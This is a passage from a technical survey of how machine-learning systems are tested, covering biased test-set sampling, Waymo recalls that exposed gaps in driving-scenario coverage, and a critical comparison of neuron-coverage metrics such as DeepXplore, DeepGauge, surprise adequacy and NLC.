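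The assumption about place is the hardest to fix with more data. Hauer and colleagues note that more recording in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of the mountains. In the formula, a scenario type that never occurs where the cameras record has p = 0 there, so no sample from that area is large enough to include it. A taxi fleet operator can at least decide where its cars go, while a chatbot's maker has no such control over what users request.

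### Image datasets

In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that for most image-recognition tasks, no set of test images can be shown to be sufficient. Their argument rests more on how people choose test images than on the vast number of possible ones. Dataset builders typically decide on some classes, then fill each with images from search engines or their own cameras. This is *quota sampling*, in which the choice within each class is not random. For example, a dataset taken from the internet cannot include a picture that nobody put there.

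Adding more test images does not correct a biased sample. Suppose a model gets 90% of real images right, and those images are twice as likely to enter the test set as the ones it gets wrong, perhaps because clear, well-lit pictures are easier to find. Its measured accuracy will be 1.8 ÷ 1.9, or about 95%, so the apparent error rate will be about half the true one. Collecting a billion more images in the same way would narrow the margin of error around 95% but would not bring the estimate closer to 90%.

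Goldman and Tsotsos express this with a result from survey statistics. If n is the number of test images, N the number of possible images and σ² the variance of the model's correctness from image to image, then

mean squared error ≈ ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²,

where ρ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right, and ρ² is an average over possible samples. For a random sample, ρ² averages about 1/N, so N cancels out and the error shrinks as n grows. Without random sampling N need not cancel, and the best general upper limit on the error is about σ², however many images there are. They mention a survey in which a non-random sample of 250,000 people was worth no more than a random sample of ten.

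The paper goes too far in concluding that anyone who wants to be confident of accuracy to within 5 percentage points must test at least half of all possible images. It bases this on a calculation that assumes ρ = 0.1, in which testing half of all images is no better than testing a random sample of 100, with an average error of up to 5 points. But ρ cannot be as large as 0.1 when the test set is a tiny fraction of the population. The paper itself quotes a bound showing that ρ² is at most about n/N, the fraction of all images that are tested. For a million images out of 10²⁰, ρ is therefore at most 0.0000001. A modest test set may therefore be quite accurate, but its owners cannot demonstrate this because ρ can't be estimated from the test set alone.

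Goldman and Tsotsos limit the claim to uses where someone must show that the failure rate is below a threshold, and they allow exceptions. A hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year can treat the collection as a random sample of its own X-rays if these change little from year to year. Applying the result to other hospitals requires another assumption. Similarly, a taxi company that records every trip in one city has better grounds for its list than someone building an image collection, as long as the claim is limited to that city and period.

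### Situations a car should not have to handle

Even with a perfect sample of traffic, testers must decide which situations the car should be able to handle. Li and colleagues consider validation complete when an autopilot passes every scenario it could handle safely under *nominal conditions*, the conditions its makers designed it for. They think tests can realistically cover only some of these scenarios.

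Adding more and harder scenarios can also make the results worse. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 simulated accidents that the automatic tool AV-Fuzzer generated. The other vehicles were to blame for 151 of them. In another study, which placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed, the other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. A tester who counts such crashes as failures rejects a car for accidents it could not have avoided. The opposite error is to accept a car because it passed tests that didn't require it to react.

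Li and colleagues assume that other road users obey the rules and that there are no temporary construction sites, to avoid blaming the car unfairly. This makes the tests easier to interpret, but cars in service encounter both rule-breakers and roadworks. Even with these assumptions, Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees for an autopilot's essential properties, partly because most of the autopilots they tried were inconsistent from one test to the next.

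### After release

A list that was complete on the day of release can become incomplete, and old test results can become unreliable even when the list stays the same. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that stopped for a school bus but sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing. The cars had long had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then classified themselves as blocking the bus and drove on. Waymo first noticed this on 22 September while monitoring cars in service, and later recalled 3,067 vehicles. The list of scenarios didn't need a new entry for stopped school buses, but a change elsewhere in the software had made earlier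 passes in that scenario unreliable.

The repair did not cover every way the same mistake could happen. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, describes a case in Austin in January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered no, and the car passed the bus while children were boarding.

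The way a system is used can also change. By December 2025, Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver, roughly 14 times Burton's distance. But according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only that November, so nearly all of those miles came before the new service.

Waymo's cars soon had trouble with freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, they drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active roadworks in a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much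 priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in a construction zone.

Waymo's account does not include the tests it ran before release, so the gap could have been in its list of scenario types or in its choice of instances. The problem was discovered on public roads. Twelve of the thirteen events fell on two days, which suggests that they were not independent. Such clustering is expected when many cars with the same software meet the same sort of closure.

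When freeway service resumed on 25 June, Waymo already knew about construction zones, but having that type of situation on the list did not keep its cars out of them. In November three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports. Waymo said that there was no collision on Highway 101 and nobody was hurt, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. At the end of the month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

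An operator can also respond to a gap by narrowing the domain, so that the list has less to cover. Waymo did this after one of its empty cars detected deep water on a 40 mph road in April 2026, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the interim remedy, which used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Narrowing the domain works only if the operator can tell in time that conditions have left it. In May, Waymo cars got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo said the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory.

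## Neuron coverage: how it is computed and why it was proposed

A list of usage scenarios can always be incomplete because people have to think of them, whereas anyone with access to a network can list all its neurons. Pei and colleagues proposed covering the neurons in 2017, as part of DeepXplore, a tool that generates test inputs for neural networks. *A Whitebox Solution for Blackbox-Like Behaviors*, a commentary on a later, shorter version of the DeepXplore paper, praised the work by predicting that other researchers would all claim to have beaten it.

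### The formula

A neuron counts as covered when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test. In symbols,

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| ÷ |N|.

Here N is the set of all neurons in the network, T is the set of test inputs, out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x, and t is the threshold. The vertical bars mean "the number of items in", so the formula divides the number of covered neurons by the total number of neurons. Suppose a network has four neurons, A to D. If one test pushes A and B above the threshold and another pushes B and C above it, coverage is 3/4.

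The formula that Pei and colleagues printed mistakenly uses "for all" (∀) instead of "there exists" (∃), so a neuron would count as covered only if every test activated it. In the example, coverage would be 1/4 because only B responds to both tests. Adding tests could never raise the score. Their text gives the intended meaning, that a neuron is covered if its output exceeds the threshold "for at least one input". The same error appears in *CAGFuzz* (2019), *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025). *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) uses the correct symbol.

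Definitions also differ on whether a neuron's output must exceed the threshold or only reach it. *Fuzzing the brain* (2025), a paper on AI-controlled devices that stimulate the nervous system, counts a neuron as covered if its output reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0, that rule would make the measure useless for ReLU neurons, because their outputs are never below 0 and any single test would cover all of them.

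### Scaling, and what counts as one neuron

Different layers can produce numbers of very different sizes, so a single threshold would be strict for one layer and lenient for another. Where this happens, Pei and colleagues rescale the outputs in each layer to lie between 0 and 1:

scaled output = (output − lowest in layer) ÷ (highest in layer − lowest in layer).

This scaling makes a neuron's activation depend on the other outputs in its layer. If four neurons in a layer output 0, 1, 2 and 4, their scaled outputs are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and three of them pass a threshold of 0.2. If another input raises the last output to 20 and leaves the others unchanged, the scaled outputs are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1, so the two middle neurons no longer count as active. The highest output in a layer is also scaled to 1, however small it is, unless all the outputs in the layer are equal.

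Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with six neurons, five in a hidden layer and one in the output layer. For one input, four of the six have scaled activations above 0, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 4/6, or 67%. Only one is above 0.75, so at that threshold the same network and input give a coverage of 1/6, or 17%. Because of the scaling, 1/6 is also the lowest score this network could get from a test in which the hidden neurons' activations are not all equal.

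The number of neurons in a network depends on what counts as one neuron. Many image networks use *convolution*, which applies one small set of weights, a filter, at every position in the image and produces a grid of outputs. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) treats each filter as one neuron and averages its grid into a single number before comparing it with the threshold. A filter that outputs 1 in a hundredth of the picture and 0 elsewhere then averages only 0.01, even if that hundredth contains a pedestrian. Counting each position in the grid as a neuron avoids the averaging but greatly increases the total. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in a driving network where Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669, so coverage percentages from those two papers measure different things, even at the same threshold.

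### The argument for counting neurons

Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage by analogy with ordinary software. Each statement in a program transforms the results of earlier statements, much as each neuron transforms the outputs of earlier neurons. A test suite that never runs a statement cannot reveal a bug in it. Their example is a program with a faulty branch that runs only when the input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef, one of the 4.3 billion values that 32 bits can hold. Random tests would almost certainly miss the fault, but a coverage report would at least mark the branch as untested.

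They acknowledged that networks have no explicit branches. A statement either runs or doesn't, while a neuron's influence on later neurons shrinks gradually as its output falls and disappears only at zero. Neuron coverage uses a threshold to classify each neuron as active or inactive, but nothing in the network determines what the threshold should be. Branch coverage also requires tests for both outcomes of a decision, whereas a suite can reach full neuron coverage without any test in which a particular neuron is inactive. If that neuron normally helps to rule out a wrong answer, a tester may need to try an input that leaves it inactive.

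To show what random tests miss, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. The network might mistake a red-nosed face, such as a clown's, for a car, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to include such a picture.

The example is a good argument for testing unusual combinations, but neuron coverage does not count combinations. A photograph of a red car activates the "red" neuron, and a photograph of an ordinary face activates the "nose" neuron. Those two tests cover both neurons, even though neither shows a clown. Even a digit classifier with 268 neurons has 35,778 pairs of neurons, which is one reason researchers later proposed finer measures.

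Pei and colleagues also argue, citing two earlier studies, that each neuron tends to detect a specific feature of the input by itself. If this were true of all neurons, activating every neuron would mean testing every feature the network had learned to detect. They caution in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object or property.

They also offered some evidence of their own from 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits, counting the neurons that each pair activated in the 268-neuron classifier. On average, one image activated about 84 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. A second image therefore covered about 10 new neurons if it showed the same digit and about 38 if it showed a different one.

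This is evidence that coverage responds to variety in the tests. Pei and colleagues also concluded that coverage estimates how many of the network's rules the tests have used, but their experiment doesn't establish that, because they never identified a rule. They also compared inputs that a tester can already tell apart by their labels. Coverage would be more useful if it revealed differences that the labels don't show, such as an odd way of writing a 7 that the network handles differently.

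Tian and colleagues, who applied neuron coverage to driving networks, also assumed that a network behaves similarly on inputs with similar neuron coverage, so one test can represent all of them. Taken literally, this cannot be right, since two inputs can each activate 30% of the neurons without sharing any active neurons. Comparing which neurons are active would be more reasonable, but it would still leave open whether one test is enough for a class, the same problem that arose with scenario types.

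### Searching for disagreement

DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to guide a search for new tests. It needs at least two networks built for the same task, and the search works as follows:

1. Take an input that all the networks put in the same class, such as a picture they all label "car".
2. Choose one of the networks at random, and choose a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the objective below.
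4. Change the input slightly in the direction that raises the objective, within limits meant to keep it realistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chosen network disagrees with the others. Save that input as a test, record which neurons it activated, and move on to the next starting input.

The objective is

(other networks' scores for "car") − λ₁ × (chosen network's score for "car") + λ₂ × (output of the inactive neuron).

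The first two terms favour inputs on which the networks' predictions differ, and the third favours inputs that raise the inactive neuron's output towards the threshold. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. The calculation in step 3 resembles the one used in training, except that DeepXplore changes the input instead of the weights.

The limits allow three kinds of change to images: lightening or darkening the whole picture, covering part of it with a small rectangle, or adding tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the tool may add entries to the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, but may not delete any, so that the app keeps working. In the best-known result, a driving network correctly steered left on one image of a road but steered right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version.

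Disagreement between the networks serves as the oracle, but it does not show which network is wrong, and sometimes none is. Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017) points out that a car can often turn either way safely, so someone may have to check the disagreements by hand. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) ran the published code on digit classifiers and found that it reported some correct answers as errors and missed errors that all the networks shared.

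### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tried the tool on 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons, 94,059 of them in a single photograph classifier. Starting from 2,000 inputs per network, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each. On a laptop, the tool took about a second on average to produce a test that exposed a disagreement. The 2017 results showed that networks with excellent test scores could fail after a simple change in lighting.

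How much neuron coverage contributed is less clear. Pei and colleagues ran the search on digit classifiers three times with the coverage term and three times without it:

| Run | Disagreements without / with coverage term | Neuron coverage without / with | Average distance from starting image without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 / 776 | 69.4% / 70.6% | 237.9 / 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 / 680 | 66.7% / 67.8% | 194.6 / 253.2 |
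| 3 | 734 / 658 | 68.9% / 70.2% | 170.8 / 182.7 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues still count the experiment as a success because the tests became more diverse, and they consider a few disagreements with different causes more useful than many with the same cause. That principle is sensible, but they measure diversity as the total change in pixel values between a generated image and its starting image. In this experiment, the tool could only make whole images lighter or darker, so higher diversity mainly means a larger change in brightness. That is weak evidence that the tests exposed a wider range of causes.

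The search also produced, on average, 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of randomly chosen test images, and 33.2% higher than the same number of *adversarial examples*, inputs altered very slightly so that a network gets them wrong. A tool designed to activate inactive neurons should reach higher coverage than methods that aren't, so this comparison shows that the search works, but not whether the extra coverage makes the tests better.

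Pei and colleagues reached 100% coverage on all 15 networks using 6 to 35 starting inputs, in at most about three minutes per network. For the digit, photograph and driving networks, the 100% figure excludes the fully connected layers, where each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Some neurons in those layers were very hard to activate.

Even large test sets can leave neurons uncovered at a high threshold. At 0.75, the standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 30 of 52 neurons (57.7%) in one classifier, 113 of 148 (76.4%) in a second and 224 of 268 (83.6%) in a third. The classifiers got more than 98% of those digits right. The test set may be too narrow, leaving behaviour that involves the uncovered neurons untested, or there may be no digit that would raise those neurons' outputs so close to the highest in their layers. We can't tell from the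 percentages which explanation is right. For the PDF malware detectors, the standard test set covered every neuron.

Finally, Pei and colleagues added 100 generated inputs to the 60,000 training images of each digit classifier, labeled them by the networks' majority vote, and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with 100 random or adversarial images. Elsewhere in the paper, the same three designs start with accuracies of 98.3% to 99.0%, which leaves less than two percentage points to gain, so the larger improvements probably come from a lower starting point or a different set of test images. The search also chose the added images for disagreement between the networks as well as for coverage, and the experiment does not separate the two effects, so it provides some evidence that DeepXplore's inputs are useful for training but very little about coverage.

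In correspondence that Foretellix published in June 2017, Pei and colleagues agreed that full coverage offers no guarantee about all possible bugs. They later added that the search cannot show that errors are absent, and that the permitted changes do not capture all the distortions a camera meets in real use.

### Choosing the threshold

The 2017 paper sets the threshold at 0 for the main search, 0.25 for the diversity experiment, and 0.75 for the comparison with line coverage, in which ten random inputs covered at most 34% of any network's neurons. Tian and colleagues chose 0.2.

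These choices affect measured coverage more than most differences between test suites do. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured neuron coverage in eight networks, using 100 images for each. Average coverage was 85.61% at a threshold of 0, 22.79% at 0.2, 4.78% at 0.5 and 1.20% at 0.75. In one large image classifier, the same 100 images covered 96.46% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 0.16% at 0.75.

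The threshold can also change which network looks better tested. Li, Mao and colleagues measured ten image classifiers on full test sets of 10,000 images. Three of them had these results:

| Threshold | 7-layer LeNet | 19-layer VGG | 54-layer ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 82.56% | 88.33% | 99.95% |
| 0.45 | 77.13% | 77.13% | 97.95% |
| 0.6 | 70.54% | 66.12% | 83.78% |
| 0.75 | 67.05% | 41.52% | 58.88% |
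| 0.9 | 64.34% | 17.09% | 20.36% |

The ResNet has the highest coverage and the LeNet the lowest at a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.9 the LeNet has more than three times the coverage of either of the others. This is not a controlled comparison of designs, because the LeNet classifies digits and the other two classify small colour photographs. But a regulator who required 80% coverage would pass all three networks at a threshold of 0.3 and none at 0.75, on the same tests.

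### How quickly coverage fills up

A low threshold has a different drawback. If each neuron had a 31% chance of being active for any given image, which is the average in the experiment with pairs of digits, and these chances were independent, the expected coverage after m images would be

1 − (1 − 0.31)ᵐ.

Ten images would cover about 98% of the neurons. Actual coverage rises more slowly, because some neurons respond to nearly every input and others to very few, but in small networks it still rises fast. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 randomly chosen digits covered close to 100% of a classifier's neurons. Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that was harder to complete, because one that fills up early can no longer guide a search, so they used a different measure in their own tool.

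Sekhon and Fleming found that two generated images covered every neuron in LeNet-1, the smallest of the three digit classifiers, at a threshold of 0, because most inputs activate nearly all of its neurons. They kept searching after coverage reached 100% and found many more inputs on which the networks disagreed.

Pei and colleagues rejected line coverage because a handful of inputs brought it to 100%. In LeNet-1, neuron coverage has the same defect at a threshold of 0. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes this defect, but then the 10,000 standard test images together leave 22 of the 52 neurons uncovered.

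## Finer measures of a network's internal activity

Plain neuron coverage records only whether each neuron's output exceeds a single threshold, and when that threshold is low, a few dozen images can bring coverage close to 100%. Since 2018, researchers have proposed stricter measures. Like neuron coverage, they are forms of *structural coverage*, meaning that testers calculate them from a network's internals. Some divide a neuron's output into levels, and others measure one neuron's effect on another, distance from the training data, or how neurons vary together. Each measure either requires an arbitrary choice or gives up something that testers need.

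### Levels, extremes and rankings

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with a range for each neuron. They ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest output. They call the range between these values the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region.

Suppose that a neuron's outputs ran from −2 to 8 in training, and that four tests now produce outputs of 1, 5, 5.5 and 9.5. If testers divide the range into five equal sections, the measures give these results for the neuron:

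| Measure | Items on the list | Items covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | above 0 | above 0 | 1/1 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 5 | five sections from −2 to 8 | 0 to 2, and 4 to 6 | 2/5 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | below −2, and above 8 | above 8 | 1/2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | above 8 | above 8 | 1/1 |

The score for a network is the number of covered items across all its neurons, divided by the number of listed items.

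Full *k-multisection coverage* means that every neuron has produced outputs in each of the k sections of its training range, so one moderately high output is not enough to cover a neuron. Each test puts a neuron into at most one section, so 100% coverage takes at least k tests. Ma and colleagues set k at 1,000 and 10,000. In LeNet-5, the digit classifier with 268 neurons, the 10,000 standard test images covered 68.5% of the sections with k = 1,000 and 37.2% with k = 10,000. For two large photograph classifiers, they used 5,000 test images, which could cover at most 50% of the sections with k = 10,000. The images covered 13.5% in one classifier and 22.8% in the other.

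The sections also depend on the most extreme training input. If one odd image produces an output of 100 and all the others produce outputs between 0 and 10, even the training data leave eight of ten equal sections empty.

*Neuron boundary coverage* measures whether tests push neurons outside the range of values they output in training, which a suite can fail to do even if it covers every neuron. A score of 100% means that tests have pushed every neuron both above and below its range. *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only the neurons pushed above their ranges. Low scores are normal for both, because test data that resemble the training data should rarely push neurons outside their ranges. Based on the percentages that Ma and colleagues give, the 10,000 digits pushed about 40 of LeNet-5's 268 neurons above their ranges and about six below. Some neurons cannot be pushed below their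 ranges at all, because a ReLU neuron that output 0 for any training image can never go lower.

Testers can also change the range's limits. When Ma and colleagues raised each neuron's upper limit by half a standard deviation of its outputs, LeNet-5's strong activation coverage fell from 14.9% to 3.4%.

*Top-k coverage* uses the rank of a neuron's activation instead of its size. A neuron counts as covered if it is among the k most active neurons in its layer for at least one test, and the score is the percentage of neurons covered. This needs no threshold and works even when some layers produce much larger numbers than others. The choice of k still affects the score, which for LeNet-5 was 49.3% with k = 1 and 72.4% with k = 3. In the output layer of a classifier, full top-1 coverage means only that the network has given each possible answer at least once.

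Like plain neuron coverage, these measures treat neurons one at a time, so they do not require tests of unusual combinations, such as the red-nosed face. Ma and colleagues therefore also counted *top-k patterns*, where a pattern combines the k most active neurons from each layer. This measure can be too fine to be useful. In one photograph classifier, 5,000 images produced 4,999 patterns even for k = 1, so counting patterns was almost the same as counting tests.

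### Whether one neuron changes another

Aviation guidance requires the most critical flight software to pass a demanding form of coverage called *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC. A decision in a program can depend on several conditions, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues give the example of a decision that is true when (a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4. Four tests are enough:

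| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition, tests 3 and 4 only in the second, and tests 1 and 4 only in the third. The decision changes between the two tests in each pair.

Sun and colleagues carried this over to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. The items to cover are pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, and covering one takes two tests. A neuron is "on" if its sum before the ReLU is zero or more, and "off" if the sum is negative. There are four versions:

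- *Sign-sign coverage*: the earlier neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the later neuron switches.
- *Value-sign coverage*: no neuron in the earlier layer switches, but the earlier neuron's value changes by a chosen amount, and the later neuron switches.
- *Sign-value coverage*: the earlier neuron is the only one in its layer to switch, and the later neuron's value changes by a chosen amount without switching.
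- *Value-value coverage*: the values of both neurons change by chosen amounts, but neither the later neuron nor any neuron in the earlier layer switches.

A score of 100% means that, for every pair, some two tests in the suite have shown the required change. There can be far more pairs than neurons. One of the digit classifiers in the experiments had hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, for a total of 152 neurons but 2,860 pairs between adjacent layers.

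A ReLU network becomes a linear function once every neuron's on-or-off state is fixed. Sun and colleagues could therefore generate tests by using a standard optimisation program to search for the smallest change to an image that produces the states they want. This gave sign-sign coverage of 86.7% to 100% on ten digit classifiers. For networks too large for this method, they used a less exact gradient-based search, like DeepXplore's.

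Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, leaving aside sums of exactly zero, because a neuron that switches must be on in one of the two tests. Sun and colleagues also present it as evidence that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one, but their own worked example does not support this. It uses a small network in which neurons A, B and C feed neuron D, whose sum is 2A − 7B + C:

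| Input | A | B | C | D's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 (off) | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | 0 (off) | 2 | 0 (off) | −14 |

B's sum is exactly 0 for the first input, which counts as on, so A is the only neuron in its layer to switch. D also switches, so the pair A–D counts as covered, even though B turned D off. D's sum of −14 comes entirely from B, which rose from 0 to 2 without switching. If B had stayed at 0, D's sum would have been 0 and D would have stayed on. Unlike a condition that stays true in a program, a neuron can change a great deal while staying on.

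A still longer list would require a test for every combination of neurons being on or off across the whole network. With 152 hidden neurons there could be up to 2¹⁵², or about 10⁴⁵, combinations, which Sun and colleagues regard as intractable. A stricter measure is also not necessarily better, because no theory guarantees that a criterion that includes another will detect more faults, as Kim and colleagues point out in their 2026 critique of coverage measures.

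### Distance from the training data

Under boundary coverage, a neuron's output just above its training maximum covers the same item as an output ten times as high. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) wanted a measure that keeps this difference and can also rank individual inputs. They define the *surprise* of an input as the difference between the network's activations for it and its activations for the training data. Kim and Yoo later co-wrote the 2026 critique.

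All the activations for one input form its *activation trace*, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. For a classifier, the distance-based version is

surprise = a ÷ b,

where a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace that the network put in the same class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. Suppose the network labels a picture "cat". If the nearest cat trace is 3 units away, and 6 units separate that trace from the nearest trace of anything else, the surprise is 0.5. A picture 9 units from the same cat trace would have a surprise of 1.5. A second version estimates how densely the training traces crowd around the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density. It also works for tasks without classes, such as steering.

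*Surprise coverage* turns this into a score for a test suite. Testers choose an upper limit U, divide the range from 0 to U into equal buckets, and calculate the share of buckets that contain at least one test. A suite that scores 100% has inputs at every level from familiar to strange, up to the limit.

The limit is necessary because surprise has no maximum, and very surprising inputs may be irrelevant. A traffic sign, for example, would not help test a classifier of animal photographs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo had to set U by hand, choosing 2,000 for a digit classifier, 100 for an object classifier and 5 for one of the driving networks in the density version. If a suite fills every bucket between 0 and 1 and none above, its coverage is 100% with U = 1 and 50% with U = 2.

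Surprise also measures distance but not direction. A dark photograph and an upside-down one can be equally surprising and fall into the same bucket, so a test suite might fill every bucket with a single kind of distortion at increasing strengths.

There is good evidence that surprise carries some information about individual inputs. Both image classifiers that Kim, Feldt and Yoo examined were less accurate on the more surprising test images. But the result can depend heavily on which layer the activations come from. They used the density version to separate ordinary digits from one type of adversarial example, and it scored 99.48% with activations from an early layer but 37.96% with those from the last hidden layer. Guessing would score 50%. The last hidden layer scored lower than that because the altered images were less surprising there than the originals.

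### Neurons that vary together

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, objected to thresholds and buckets altogether. They also argued that a neuron is not an independent unit like a statement in a program, because the neurons in a layer process an input jointly. They set out eight requirements for a better measure. It should describe continuous outputs exactly and account for how neurons correlate, how their outputs are distributed and how densely those outputs cluster. It should also be able to use the training data, run fast on modern hardware, update with little computation as tests arrive, and need no settings. According to their table, none of a dozen earlier measures meets all eight.

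Their own measure, NLC (short for Neural Coverage), is built on covariance. The *variance* of a neuron is the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. The *covariance* of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons,

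layer score = (sum of the absolute covariances of all m × m pairs) ÷ m²,

and NLC is the sum of the layer scores. There is no 100%. A higher value is supposed to indicate a more diverse suite.

To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared 10,000 different photographs with 10,000 noisy copies of just 100 of them. They measured how much each set added to the coverage reached by the training data. In one network, k-multisection coverage with 100 sections rose by 8.5 percentage points for the different photographs and 27.0 for the noisy copies, whereas NLC rose by 1.03 for the different photographs and 0.05 for the noisy copies.

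Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on the point of view, and that noisy copies may be diverse in the activations they produce. That is a fair objection to treating the ranking as the standard for judging every measure. But anyone testing a system for real use would prefer 10,000 different photographs to noisy copies, and a measure that rises three times as much for the noisy copies is a poor guide to choosing test images.

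### What is wrong with NLC

The more serious criticism is that NLC can fall when testers add tests, as it did in the earlier one-neuron example when tests with activations of ±5 were added to those with ±10. Yuan and colleagues address this by updating the score only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by running the same test images through three networks in 20 random orders. For small photographs, the lowest score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. For larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the gap was between 7.46% and 10.42%.

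With two neurons, the NLC score can also fall when a suite tries more combinations. Suppose one test gives activations of (+1, +1) and another gives (−1, −1). Both variances and the covariance are 1, so the layer score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Now add tests that give (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), so the suite covers all four combinations. The variances are still 1, but the covariance drops to 0 and the score to 0.5. Under the rule of updating only when the score rises, the two new combinations would not count.

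Adding up the covariances also discards their pattern. Kim and colleagues compare two layers of three neurons, all with a variance of 4. In one layer, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third neurons covary, with a covariance of 2. The sum includes each covariance twice, so the absolute values add up to 16 for both layers, and the layers have the same score.

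They suggest instead using the determinant of the table of covariances, a standard measure of the volume over which a set of points spreads. This gives 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. It also gives the right ranking in the example with four combinations, where it rises from 0 to 1. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it would still have no maximum and could fall as tests are added. Another practical drawback is that it is zero whenever a suite contains no more tests than the layer has neurons.

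NLC also adds up the layers, and in all of Kim and colleagues' experiments the last layer supplied over 89% of the total. Deeper layers may well matter more, but NLC gives them more weight only because their values vary more. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes none of the network's outputs, yet the scaled-up layer would contribute 100 times as much to NLC. Its k-multisection coverage would stay the same, since its values and their training range would both grow tenfold. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, though one suite may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, with no overall winner.

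### Arbitrary thresholds or no stopping point

Yuan and colleagues had answered part of this criticism in their original paper. They wrote that coverage of a network is not simply analogous to coverage of a program, where a statement either runs or does not. They did not try to set a maximum for NLC, and advised developers to make the value as high as they could. They also pointed out that a maximum can mislead. With a threshold of 0.2, the training images alone brought one network to 100% neuron coverage. The measure could not guide further testing after that, although most combinations of activations remained untried.

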